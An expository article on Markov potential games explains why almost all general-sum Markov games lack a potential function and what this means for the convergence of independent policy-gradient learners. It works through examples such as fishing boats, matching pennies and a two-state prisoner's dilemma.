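# Why general-sum Markov games lack a potential function, and what that costs learning agents

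## What does a potential function do for learning agents?

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting over many steps in a shared environment. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. The environment has a finite number of states. At each step, the agents all observe the state and simultaneously choose actions, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The game is general-sum when nothing restricts how the agents' rewards relate, so their interests may coincide in one state and conflict in another. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who study programs that learn from reward alongside each other, use Markov games as a basic model.

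A potential function is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own long-run payoff whenever that agent alone changes its behaviour. Most general-sum Markov games don't have one. In those that do, agents that each pursue only their own reward are in effect all increasing the same quantity, which lets researchers prove that their behaviour converges.

For example, two boats fish a lake that is either stocked or empty. On a stocked lake, a boat catches 3 tonnes in a season if it fishes hard and 2 tonnes if it fishes lightly. The lake stays stocked if both boats fish lightly, but if either fishes hard, it is empty from the next season on and neither boat catches anything again.

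A stationary policy is a rule that gives action probabilities from the current state alone, the same at every time. For a boat it comes down to one number, the probability of fishing lightly while the lake is stocked. An agent's value is its expected sum of rewards from a given start state $s$ when all agents follow given policies $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_i(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

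The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0\le\gamma<1$, is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this step's. With $\gamma=0.9$, two boats that always fish lightly each earn a discounted total of $2+1.8+1.62+\dots=20$.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε this way. Both boats fishing lightly is an equilibrium, because a boat that switches to fishing hard gets 3 tonnes once and nothing afterwards. Both boats fishing hard is also an equilibrium, because each gets 3 tonnes, while a boat that switches to fishing lightly gets only 2 because the other still empties the lake.

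Independent learning means that each agent updates its own policy from the state and its own rewards, without knowing the others' rewards or policies. The simplest such learner uses policy gradient. It finds the direction in which a small change to its action probabilities would raise its own value most, takes a step in that direction, and moves to the nearest valid probabilities if the step makes them invalid. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that this is difficult because each agent treats its environment as fixed, even though the environment includes other agents that keep changing.

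### The potential in a one-shot game

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games in 1996, for games with a single round. A function $\phi$ of the joint action is a potential if, for every agent $i$, every pair of its actions $x$ and $y$ and every choice $z$ of the others,

$$r_i(y,z)-r_i(x,z)=\phi(y,z)-\phi(x,z).$$

The important word is "every". One function has to track the incentives of all agents at once, although their rewards may be quite different. The prisoner's dilemma shows that this does not require friendly interests:

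| First agent, second agent | Payoffs | Number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | 0 |
| cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | 1 |
| defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | 1 |
| defect, defect | −2, −2 | 2 |

An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains exactly 1, whatever the other does. Its payoff rises from −1 to 0 against a cooperator and from −3 to −2 against a defector. The number of defectors also rises by 1, so that number is a potential function for the game. Subtracting this number from the first agent's payoff leaves −1 when the second agent cooperates and −4 when it defects. This remainder, called the dummy term, greatly affects the first agent's welfare but has no effect on its choice.

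*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) counts congestion games, such as drivers choosing roads, among the classical potential games. Suppose a road with $k$ drivers costs each of them $c(k)$. Add up $c(1)+c(2)+\dots+c(k)$ for each road, then add the results over all roads. When a driver leaves a road with $k$ drivers for one with $m$ others, the sum loses $c(k)$ and gains $c(m+1)$. The sum therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's own cost, even though no driver cares about the sum.

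If agents in a potential game improve their choices one at a time, each switch raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many joint actions, so the process must stop at an equilibrium. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) does not count this procedure as independent learning, because someone has to schedule the turns. If agents switch simultaneously, the process may never stop. For example, two people who meet in a corridor and both sidestep the same way are playing a game with a potential (1 if they pass, 0 if they collide), but they can keep blocking each other forever, because the potential only tracks moves that one agent makes alone. Learners that all update at once therefore have to take small steps.

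### The Markov version and the common hill

In a Markov potential game the same condition applies to values instead of one-step rewards. There must be a function $\Phi$ such that

$$V_i(s,\mu,\pi_{-i})-V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(s,\mu,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every start state $s$, every policy $\pi_i$ of that agent, every policy $\mu$ that it could adopt instead, and all policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others. Leonardos and colleagues work from this definition, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, gives it in the same form. It asks for much more than the one-shot condition does. A value includes the effect of an agent's policy on which states come up later, and $\Phi$ has to match that effect as well.

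A short rearrangement turns the definition into something easier to use. Fix the start state and the others' policies, and move the terms in $\pi_i$ to one side:

$$V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=V_i(s,\mu,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(s,\mu,\pi_{-i}).$$

Of agent $i$'s two policies, the left side contains only $\pi_i$ and the right side only $\mu$, and both are arbitrary. So the difference between value and potential cannot depend on agent $i$'s policy at all. Call it $U_i(s,\pi_{-i})$. Then

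$$V_i(s,\pi)=\Phi(s,\pi)+U_i(s,\pi_{-i}).$$

This is the Markov form of the dummy term. Conversely, if all the values split this way, subtracting two values for the same agent cancels $U_i$ and gives back the definition. So a Markov game is a potential game exactly when every agent's value is a common part plus a part that the agent cannot influence.

Now differentiate with respect to agent $i$'s own action probabilities. The dummy term contributes nothing, and

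$$\nabla_i V_i=\nabla_i \Phi .$$

When a game has a potential function $\Phi$, the gradient of each agent's value with respect to its own policy is that agent's part of the gradient of $\Phi$. When all agents step along their own gradients, their joint move is therefore one gradient step on $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues show that projecting each agent's updated policy back onto the valid probabilities separately gives the same result as projecting them jointly, so the combined update is still a projected gradient step on $\Phi$. The agents don't need to know $\Phi$ to do this.

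The fishing boats can illustrate this if the owners pool the catch and split it equally. Both boats then have the same value, this shared value is the potential, and the dummy terms are zero. (Boats that keep their own catches have no exact potential.) If the boats fish lightly with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then on a stocked lake

$$\Phi(p,q)=\frac{3-\tfrac12(p+q)}{1-0.9\,pq}.$$

### Equilibria without randomness

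Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but in some, such as rock-paper-scissors, every equilibrium requires the agents to randomise. A Markov potential game has at least one deterministic equilibrium, in which each agent takes a fixed action in each state.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that a deterministic equilibrium exists by starting from policies that maximise $\Phi$. These policies are an equilibrium, since an agent that could gain by deviating would raise $\Phi$ above its maximum. If an agent randomises, then with the others' policies fixed it faces an ordinary one-agent decision problem, which always has a deterministic best policy. Switching to that policy leaves the agent's value unchanged, because its old policy was already a best reply, so $\Phi$ stays at its maximum. The new policies are therefore also an equilibrium, with one fewer randomising agent. Repeating this step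 until no agent randomises gives a deterministic equilibrium. The other agents' values may change along the way, but the proof only requires $\Phi$ to stay at its maximum.

### Why the climb ends at an equilibrium

Gradient methods find stationary points, where the gradient offers no further improvement. Values in Markov games are not concave in the players' policies, and without concavity a much better policy may exist some distance from a stationary point. A property called gradient domination rules this out by limiting the gain from any deviation, however large, to a constant times the gain the gradient predicts locally.

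It comes about as follows. Let $d(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the game spends in state $s$ under the current policies, and $d'(s)$ the share after agent $i$ deviates. Let $\bar A_i(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than the agent's current average behaviour in state $s$, given what the others do there. A standard identity says that the gain from the deviation is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the sum over states of $d'(s)$ times the average advantage of the new actions. That average is at most the advantage of the best action, which is never negative. Replace $d'(s)$ by $d(s)$, at the price of the largest ratio between them. The remaining sum is

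$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,\max_a \bar A_i(s,a),$$

and this is precisely the largest first-order gain that the agent's own gradient offers. If the gradient offers nothing, no deviation pays.

The constant is this ratio of visits, called the mismatch coefficient. It is finite if every state always has a positive chance of being visited, and drawing the start state at random from all states ensures this. It can still be very large when the current policies rarely reach the states that matter.

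*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves gradient domination without using a potential function, for all finite Markov games in which every state gets visited. It concludes that the stationary points and the Nash equilibria of these games are the same policies. The proof doesn't need a potential because it considers one agent at a time, with the other agents' policies fixed. Gradient domination makes every stationary point a global optimum when there is one agent, but only a set of mutual best replies when there are several.

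The potential is needed for the other half, to show that the learners get to a stationary point in the first place. Without it, the agents' gradients put together need not be the gradient of anything, and no quantity has to rise from one update to the next. With it, Leonardos and colleagues can use a textbook argument:

1. $\Phi$ is smooth. With $n$ agents and at most $A$ actions each, its gradient changes by at most $2n\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^3$ times the distance moved.
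2. If the step size is the inverse of that constant, every joint update raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the update.
3. $\Phi$ is bounded, so the squared lengths have a finite sum. Among $T$ updates, at least one has a length of order $1/\sqrt T$ or less.
4. A very short update means that hardly any uphill direction remains, and gradient domination turns this into a bound on what any agent could gain by deviating.

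The gain ε thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and the agents need a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. In full, with $S$ states and mismatch coefficient $D$, the bound is

$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma D^2 S A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound grows linearly with the number of agents, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially. Its dependence on the discount factor is much worse: at $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone multiplies the bound by ten billion. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the first $T$ joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, not necessarily the last.

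In experiments, agents can converge with much larger step sizes than the theory requires. Leonardos and colleagues ran eight agents, each choosing among four facilities, in a game with a good state and a bad one. Agents earned more when more of them chose the same facility, but if more than four did, everyone moved to the bad state and could leave it only by spreading out evenly. The theorem required a step size of about $10^{-8}$. With $10^{-4}$, the agents still converged in all ten runs, splitting between the two best facilities, which kept them out of the bad state. With $10^{-3}$, they did not converge reliably.

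### The equilibrium may be a poor one

The learners end at an equilibrium, but it can fall short in two ways. First, it may not be the highest point of $\Phi$. In the example of the pooled boats, it follows from the formula for $\Phi$ that a boat gains by fishing more lightly exactly when the other boat fishes lightly more than about 19% of the time. If both start below that figure and take small steps, each boat's gradient points towards harder fishing, and each ends with a value of 3. If both start above it, each ends with 20. The convergence theorem covers both cases, and the boats' identical interests and learning rule are the same in each, so the outcomes differ only because of the starting point.

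A third equilibrium is at the threshold, where both boats fish lightly 19% of the time and get about 2.9. It is a saddle point of $\Phi$, which rises on either side, so a small disturbance moves the learners away from it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows more generally that strict equilibria, where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, are local maxima of $\Phi$, and that equilibria in which every agent gives every action some probability are saddle points.

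Second, even the maximum of $\Phi$ need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is greatest when both agents defect, which has the lowest total payoff of the four outcomes. The potential adds up incentives to deviate but omits the dummy terms, which contain the harm that agents do to each other. Leonardos and colleagues left open how much worse than the social optimum the equilibria of a Markov potential game can be.

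### First proofs and present rates

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, trace the idea of a potential in dynamic games to a 2006 paper on a stochastic lake game, but the convergence proofs for learning agents date from 2021 and 2022. Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* reached the $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound in parallel in 2021, and both gave bounds of order $1/\varepsilon^6$ for agents that must estimate their gradients from experience. In the sampled version by Leonardos and colleagues, each agent occasionally picks an action uniformly at random, because the estimates become very noisy when some action is almost never tried.

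Later in 2021, Fox, McAleer and colleagues studied the natural policy gradient in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*. In this method, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales, so the probability of a good action grows quickly even if it starts low. Fox and colleagues proved that the agents' separate natural gradient steps again amount to one natural gradient step on $\Phi$, that $\Phi$ never falls if the step size is small enough, and that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium. This last-iterate convergence is stronger than a guarantee that some policy along the way is close to an equilibrium, but they did not prove a rate. The small step size matters, because earlier work had found chaotic behaviour at large step sizes even in one-shot potential games.

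The next proofs dealt with softmax policies, which most practitioners use. An agent stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, so it never has to project its updates back into the valid range. But the gradient for each action is multiplied by that action's probability, so a good action that the agent rarely takes gets only a tiny gradient. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* that every deterministic policy is therefore a stationary point, whether or not it is an equilibrium, which weakens gradient domination. They proved a $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound for natural gradient steps, but its constant depends on the path of learning and can be arbitrarily large. Penalizing near-zero probabilities removes that constant. However, in an experiment by Sun and colleagues, learners with such penalties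 started well and then stopped short of an exact equilibrium.

Sun and colleagues improved the rate to $1/\varepsilon$, the same order as for a single agent. Earlier proofs related the increase in $\Phi$ at each step to the square of the gain still available from deviating, while theirs relates it to the gain itself. Their proof assumes that the gap between the best and second-best actions stays positive in the limit and that stationary points are isolated. Some games have a zero gap, but in their test with three agents and random shared rewards, the gap settled at a positive number.

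| Work | What an agent uses | Steps to reach ε | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | exact gradient | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | holds for some iterate |
| Leonardos and colleagues | sampled play | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | holds for some iterate, in expectation |
| Zhang and colleagues | exact natural gradient, softmax | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | isolated stationary points |
| Sun and colleagues | exact natural gradient, softmax | $1/\varepsilon$ | average over steps, positive gap |

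As of September 2026, the main rates in Etesami's literature review for agents with exact information are still $1/\varepsilon$ under the gap condition and $1/\varepsilon^2$ without it. For agents that see only their own realised payoffs, the review cites a method by Dong and colleagues whose total Nash regret, the sum over learning steps of the largest gain from deviating, grows as $T^{4/5}$. The average regret per step therefore falls as $T^{-1/5}$. With Etesami's algorithm, the average falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ when agents hold their policies fixed while collecting data, and as $T^{-2/15}$ when they update after every observation. At the slower rate, halving the average regret takes about 180 times as many steps.

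Etesami's bounds avoid the mismatch coefficient and hold with high probability rather than on average. They also contain terms that do not shrink with more learning. One of these terms measures how much a single agent's action can change the probability of the next state, and it remains even when the potential is exact.

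## Why do almost all general-sum Markov games lack one?

Some general-sum games have a potential. When all agents get the same reward, for example, the shared value is a potential, as it is for the boats that pool their catch. Almost all general-sum games lack one in the sense that choosing the agents' rewards at random has zero probability of producing a game with a potential. Guo, Li and Zhang (2024) write in *An α-Potential Game Framework for N-Player Dynamic Games* that "most dynamic games are not Markov potential games". A test that can rule out a potential without searching through all possible functions shows why.

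### The closed-loop test

Suppose the agents change their policies one at a time and, after several changes, return to the policies they started with. At each change, write down how much value the deviating agent gained or lost. In a game with a potential, these numbers sum to zero. If $i_k$ is the agent that makes the $k$-th of $K$ changes, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_{i_k}(s,\pi^{k})-V_{i_k}(s,\pi^{k-1})\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s,\pi^{k})-\Phi(s,\pi^{k-1})\big]=\Phi(s,\pi^{K})-\Phi(s,\pi^{0})=0.$$

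The first equality is the definition of a potential. The intermediate terms then cancel, and so do the first and last terms, because the last policies are the same as the first. Monderer and Shapley proved the result for one-shot games, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* extends it to Markov games with this proof.

Matching pennies fails the test. Two agents each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Starting from two heads, the agents can go round this loop:

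| Deviation | Coins afterwards | Payoffs afterwards | Deviating agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| second agent switches to tails | heads, tails | −1, 1 | 2 |
| first agent switches to tails | tails, tails | 1, −1 | 2 |
| second agent switches to heads | tails, heads | −1, 1 | 2 |
| first agent switches to heads | heads, heads | 1, −1 | 2 |

The gains around the loop sum to 8. A potential would have to be 8 higher at the end of the loop than at the start, but the coins show the same faces at both points, so no potential exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains 1 by switching to defection and loses 1 by switching back, so the gains around the same kind of loop sum to zero.

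Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse: if the gains sum to zero round every closed loop, the game has a potential. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, states that it is enough to check loops of four deviations, in which two agents each switch and then switch back. The potential can be built by fixing a reference policy for each agent. For any other joint policy, the agents switch to it from the reference one after another, and $\Phi$ is the sum of the gains each makes from its own switch. Swapping two consecutive switches gives a second route between the same policies, and the two routes together form a loop of four deviations. If all such loops sum to zero, the order of switching doesn't affect $\Phi$. When agent $i$ deviates, we can therefore compute $\Phi$ before and after with agent $i$ switching last. The two sums differ only in the last step, by exactly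 agent $i$'s gain.

This argument works for any set of choices, including the infinitely many policies of a Markov game, but there the loops have to include randomised policies. In a one-shot game, loops of fixed actions are enough, because an expected payoff is an average over joint actions, and averaging the potential in the same way gives a potential for randomised choices. In a Markov game, an agent that randomises draws a new action each time it visits a state, so its value is not an average over deterministic policies.

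The fishing boats show the difference. Suppose that each boat keeps its own catch, and that the boats fish lightly with probabilities $p$ and $q$. On a stocked lake their values are

$$V_1=\frac{3-p}{1-0.9\,pq},\qquad V_2=\frac{3-q}{1-0.9\,pq}.$$

Start with both boats always fishing lightly, and let the first boat switch to hard fishing and back. The second boat switches to hard fishing in one version of the loop, and to choosing between hard and light fishing with equal probability in the other:

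| Deviation | Gain if the second boat switches to hard | Gain if the second boat switches to half and half |
|---|---|---|
| first boat switches to hard | −17 | −17 |
| second boat switches | +1 | +0.5 |
| first boat returns to light | −1 | +0.64 |
| second boat returns to light | +17 | +15.45 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.41 |

Someone who checked only the deterministic policies would conclude that this game has a potential. The second loop rules it out.

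### The test on very small loops

Values in a Markov game vary smoothly with the policies, so the test also applies to very small loops. Let $x_i$ be one of agent $i$'s action probabilities and $x_j$ one of agent $j$'s. (If an agent has more than two actions, its other probabilities have to adjust so that they still sum to one.) Suppose agent $i$ raises $x_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, agent $j$ raises $x_j$ by $\delta$, and then each reverses its change in turn. The gains sum to approximately

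$$\varepsilon\delta\left(\frac{\partial^2 V_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial^2 V_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right).$$

A game therefore has a potential only if the two mixed second derivatives are equal for every pair of agents at every joint policy. Guo and colleagues give this as the standard condition for smooth games, and it is also sufficient.

The mixed derivative $\partial^2 V_i / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ measures how much a change in $x_j$ affects agent $i$'s incentive to raise $x_i$. The same derivative of $V_j$ measures how much a change in $x_i$ affects agent $j$'s incentive to raise $x_j$. A potential exists only if the two are equal. In matching pennies, the first agent wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Heads therefore becomes more attractive to the first agent as the second shows it more often, and less attractive to the second as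 the first shows it more often. If $x$ and $y$ are their probabilities of heads, the payoffs are $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and its negative, so the mixed derivatives are 4 and −4.

For the boats that keep their own catches, the two derivatives differ by

$$\frac{1.8\,(q-p)}{(1-0.9\,pq)^3},$$

which is zero only when both boats fish lightly equally often. When $q$ is larger than $p$, a change by the second boat affects the first boat's incentive more than the reverse.

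A Markov game has to meet many more of these conditions than a one-shot game, because $x_i$ and $x_j$ can belong to different states. An agent's behaviour in one state affects how often the game reaches another, and therefore the other agents' incentives there. With two agents, $S$ states and $m$ actions, each agent has $S(m-1)$ free probabilities, so there are $S^2(m-1)^2$ pairs $(x_i, x_j)$. For each pair, the derivatives have to agree at every joint policy.

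The condition also has a geometric meaning. At each joint policy, the agents' gradients together form an arrow that shows where they would all move next. If the mixed derivatives agree everywhere, these arrows are the gradient of a single function, and physicists would call the field conservative. Adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference policy $z$ then gives the potential:

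$$\Phi(\pi)=\int_0^1\sum_i \nabla_i V_i\big(z+r(\pi-z)\big)\cdot(\pi_i-z_i)\,dr.$$

If the derivatives disagree, the result of the sum depends on the path, and no function has these arrows as its gradient.

### Counting one-shot games

A one-shot game with $n$ agents and $m$ actions each has $n\,m^n$ payoffs, one for each agent and joint action. In a potential game, each agent's payoff is the potential plus a dummy term. The potential consists of $m^n$ numbers, and the dummy terms of $n\,m^{n-1}$ numbers, one for each agent and each joint action of the others. One number is redundant, because adding a constant to the potential and subtracting it from every dummy term leaves the payoffs unchanged. Potential games therefore fill

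$$m^n+n\,m^{n-1}-1$$

of the $n\,m^n$ dimensions. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, prove this count as part of a method for splitting any one-shot game into a potential part and other parts.

| Agents | Actions each | All games | Potential games | Missing dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 119 | 81 |
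| 3 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,240 | 6,143 | 4,097 |

With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, potential games account for $\frac1n+\frac1m-\frac{1}{n\,m^n}$ of the dimensions of the space of games. This share falls as $n$ and $m$ grow, and is about 20% for ten agents with ten actions each.

Almost no game has a potential, even when potential games have 7 of the 8 dimensions of the space of games. A sheet of paper with no thickness has two of a room's three dimensions, yet a point that lands at random in the room has zero probability of landing on it, so the sheet has measure zero. For two agents with two actions each, the missing dimension corresponds to one equation: the gains around the single loop of four deviations must sum to exactly zero. Random payoffs might bring the sum close to zero, but they have zero probability of making it exactly zero. For two agents with three actions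 each, four independent equations must hold at once.

### From one-shot games to Markov games

Fix the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and let only the rewards vary. A reward table then has one number for each agent, state and joint action. An agent's value is a weighted sum of its own rewards:

$$V_i(s,\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s'}d(s')\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,r_i(s',a),$$

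where $d(s')$ is again the discounted share of time in state $s'$, now for a game that starts in $s$. The weights depend on the policies and the transitions but not on the rewards. So if one reward table has the potential $\Phi$ and another has the potential $\Phi'$, the sum of the two tables has the potential $\Phi+\Phi'$, and multiplying a table by a constant multiplies its potential by the same constant. The reward tables with a potential therefore form a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space.

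A linear subspace is either the whole space or a set of measure zero. To show that almost all reward tables lack a potential, it is enough to find one that does. Let the agents play matching pennies in every state, with the same payoffs each time, and consider only policies that ignore the state. The transitions then make no difference, since the agents can expect the same rewards wherever the game goes. A gain of 2 at every step is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the loop of four deviations sums to

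$$\frac{8}{1-\gamma},$$

or 80 when $\gamma=0.9$. This is not zero, so the reward table has no potential, and the subspace is smaller than the whole space. If there are more than two agents, the others can receive nothing, and if there are more than two actions, the extra ones can count as tails. The argument therefore holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, provided that at least two agents have a real choice. It follows that a game whose transitions are also random has zero probability of having a potential.

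Matching pennies in a single state would not be enough for this proof, because later rewards can cancel the conflict. For example, each pair of coins could lead to its own final state, where rewards over time exactly offset each agent's initial win or loss. Both agents' values would then be zero whatever they did, so a constant would be a potential. Leonardos and colleagues also construct Markov potential games in which some states are zero-sum.

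The subspace's dimension depends on the transitions. If actions do not affect the transitions, a Markov game has a potential exactly when every state is a one-shot potential game, so with two agents and two actions each, the subspace again has 7/8 of the dimensions. If they do, a potential in every state does not guarantee one for the whole game. The subspace always includes the reward tables in which all agents have the same reward, so it has at least $1/n$ of the dimensions.

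### Looser definitions of a potential

The result depends on the potential matching every change in value exactly. Leonardos and colleagues define two looser versions. In a weighted potential game, the potential changes by the deviating agent's gain times a positive constant, which can differ between agents. In an ordinal potential game, the potential rises if and only if the deviating agent gains.

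These versions can be common in small games. A one-shot game with two agents and two actions each has a weighted potential whenever the two mixed derivatives have the same sign, because scaling each agent's payoffs by a positive constant can make up for any difference in size. If the payoffs are independent draws from the same normal distribution, this happens half the time. With three actions each, the game must again satisfy four equations, and the constants provide only one adjustable ratio, so weighted potential games again have measure zero.

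A game can keep an ordinal potential when its payoffs change slightly. Suppose each agent has two actions and strictly prefers the same one whatever the others do. The expected number of agents taking their preferred action is then an ordinal potential, and it remains one if every payoff changes slightly. Leonardos and colleagues extend their convergence bound to weighted potentials, but for ordinal potentials they claim only convergence in the long run, without a rate.

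### Games with a potential by design

The probability of zero applies to rewards drawn at random, but people usually choose rewards deliberately. If an engineer gives a team of robots one shared reward, the game automatically has a potential. Ding presents several such structural conditions and describes the idea behind them as a design principle in which the agents decide separately but one function captures all their incentives.

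Some systems have a potential without a shared reward. In an example from *Gradient play in stochastic games*, several users transmit data over one wireless channel. The state of user $i$ is its battery level $s_i$, and its action is its transmission power $a_i$. Its reward is

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{h_i a_i}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}h_j a_j}\Big)+\alpha s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the strength of its connection and $\alpha$ is the importance of saving battery. The first term is its data rate, which falls when others transmit. Since $\log\big(1+\frac{u}{1+v}\big)=\log(1+u+v)-\log(1+v)$, the reward equals

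$$\log\Big(1+\sum_j h_j a_j\Big)+\alpha\sum_j s_j-\Big[\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne i}h_j a_j\Big)+\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\Big].$$

The part outside the brackets is the same for every user, and the part inside contains only the other users' power and batteries. If each user chooses its power from its own battery level alone, user $i$ cannot affect the part inside the brackets now or later, so it is a dummy term and the game has a potential even though the users compete for the channel.

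Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for games in continuous time. If agents affect each other's costs but not each other's states, and the costs have a one-shot potential, the whole game has a potential for any number of agents. In road traffic, drivers do affect the state that others face. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) studies traffic with a large population of drivers and has to add a further condition to the one-shot potentials. When these conditions hold, the discounted sum of the one-shot potentials is a potential for the whole game.

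Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, note a lack of real-world games that can be proven to be Markov potential games, and say that certifying one is difficult outside special cases such as identical payoffs. A one-shot game has finitely many loops of four deviations to check, but the policies in a Markov game form a continuum, so the paper's proposed certification method is a linear program with infinitely many constraints.

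A game designed to have a potential can also lose it easily. Suppose the boat owners pool 99% of the catch and each boat keeps the remaining 1% of what it catches. The pooled part adds nothing to the sum around any loop, but the private part adds 1% of the earlier −0.41, so the loop now sums to about −0.004. The game no longer has an exact potential, although the discrepancy is tiny compared with the value of 20 that each boat gets when both fish lightly.

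## Is it enough that every state is a potential game?

A Markov game can lack a potential even when the stage game in every state, meaning the one-step game defined by that state's rewards, has one. The fishing boats that keep their own catches are an example. On a stocked lake, each boat's catch in a single season depends only on its own effort, so the total catch is a potential. On an empty lake every payoff is zero, so any constant is a potential. But the full game has no potential, because the gains around a loop of policy changes summed to −0.41 instead of zero.

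Stage potentials are much easier to check for than a potential for the whole game, so researchers have looked for extra conditions under which the first guarantee the second. Some of the published conditions are sufficient, but others are wrong, all for the same reason.

### A prisoner's dilemma with two states

*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a counterexample in which two agents play the prisoner's dilemma in every round. The payoffs are the same as before: −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector, whose partner gets −3. The state records whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. The payoffs don't depend on the state, so the number of defectors is a potential in both states.

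Suppose that play starts in the state for mutual cooperation and that the agents choose among three policies:

- *Defect*: defect in both states.
- *Coop*: cooperate after mutual cooperation, and defect otherwise.
- *Always cooperate*: cooperate in both states.

The first agent starts with *Defect* and the second with *Coop*. They then change policies in turn until they are back where they started:

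| Deviation | Policies afterwards | Deviating agent's gain | Gain at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first agent switches to *Coop* | *Coop*, *Coop* | $(2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 |
| second agent switches to *Always cooperate* | *Coop*, *Always cooperate* | 0 | 0 |
| first agent switches to *Defect* | *Defect*, *Always cooperate* | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| second agent switches to *Coop* | *Defect*, *Coop* | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 9 |
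| Sum | | $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 27 |

At γ = 0.9, the discount weights sum to 10 over all rounds and to 9 over the rounds after the first. With the initial policies, the first agent gets 0 in the first round, and then both agents defect forever, so its value is −18. When it switches to *Coop*, both agents cooperate forever and its value rises by 8 to −10. The second agent's switch to *Always cooperate* changes neither agent's value, because play never leaves the state for mutual cooperation. The first agent can then defect against a partner that never responds, which raises its value from −10 to 0. Finally, the second agent goes back to *Coop* and gets −3 once and −2 in every later round, so its value rises from −30 to −21.

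The paper says that all four gains are positive, but the second is always zero and the first is positive only if γ is above ½. The conclusion still holds because the closed-loop test depends only on the sum of the gains, which is positive for every γ above zero. At γ = 0 the sum is zero, since agents that give later rounds no weight are just playing the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### How agents come to influence their own dummy terms

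The split of an agent's payoff into the number of defectors and a dummy term (−1 against a cooperator, −4 against a defector) works in every round of the two-state game. Adding up the discounted rounds separates each gain into two parts:

| Deviation | Gain | Change in discounted number of defectors | Change in discounted dummy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| first agent switches to *Coop* | 8 | −19 | 27 |
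| second agent switches to *Always cooperate* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first agent switches to *Defect* | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| second agent switches to *Coop* | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The whole discrepancy comes from the first deviation. When the first agent stops defecting, the second agent keeps cooperating from the second round on. Facing a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 3 per round, and those rounds together have a weight of 9, for a total of 27.

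The first agent's action influences its dummy terms by changing the state, which the other agent's policy responds to. The last two deviations do not change the dummy terms because the other agent's policy, *Always cooperate* or *Defect*, ignores the state.

Leonardos and colleagues express this in a general formula. If the stage game in state $s$ has the potential $\phi_s$ and agent $i$ has the dummy term $u^i_s$ there, then

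$$V_i(s,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi_{s_t}(a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t u^i_{s_t}(a_{-i,t})\Big].$$

The first sum is the same for all agents, so it is the natural candidate for a potential. The second sum doesn't include agent $i$'s own actions, but those actions can still affect which states occur and what the other agents do in them.

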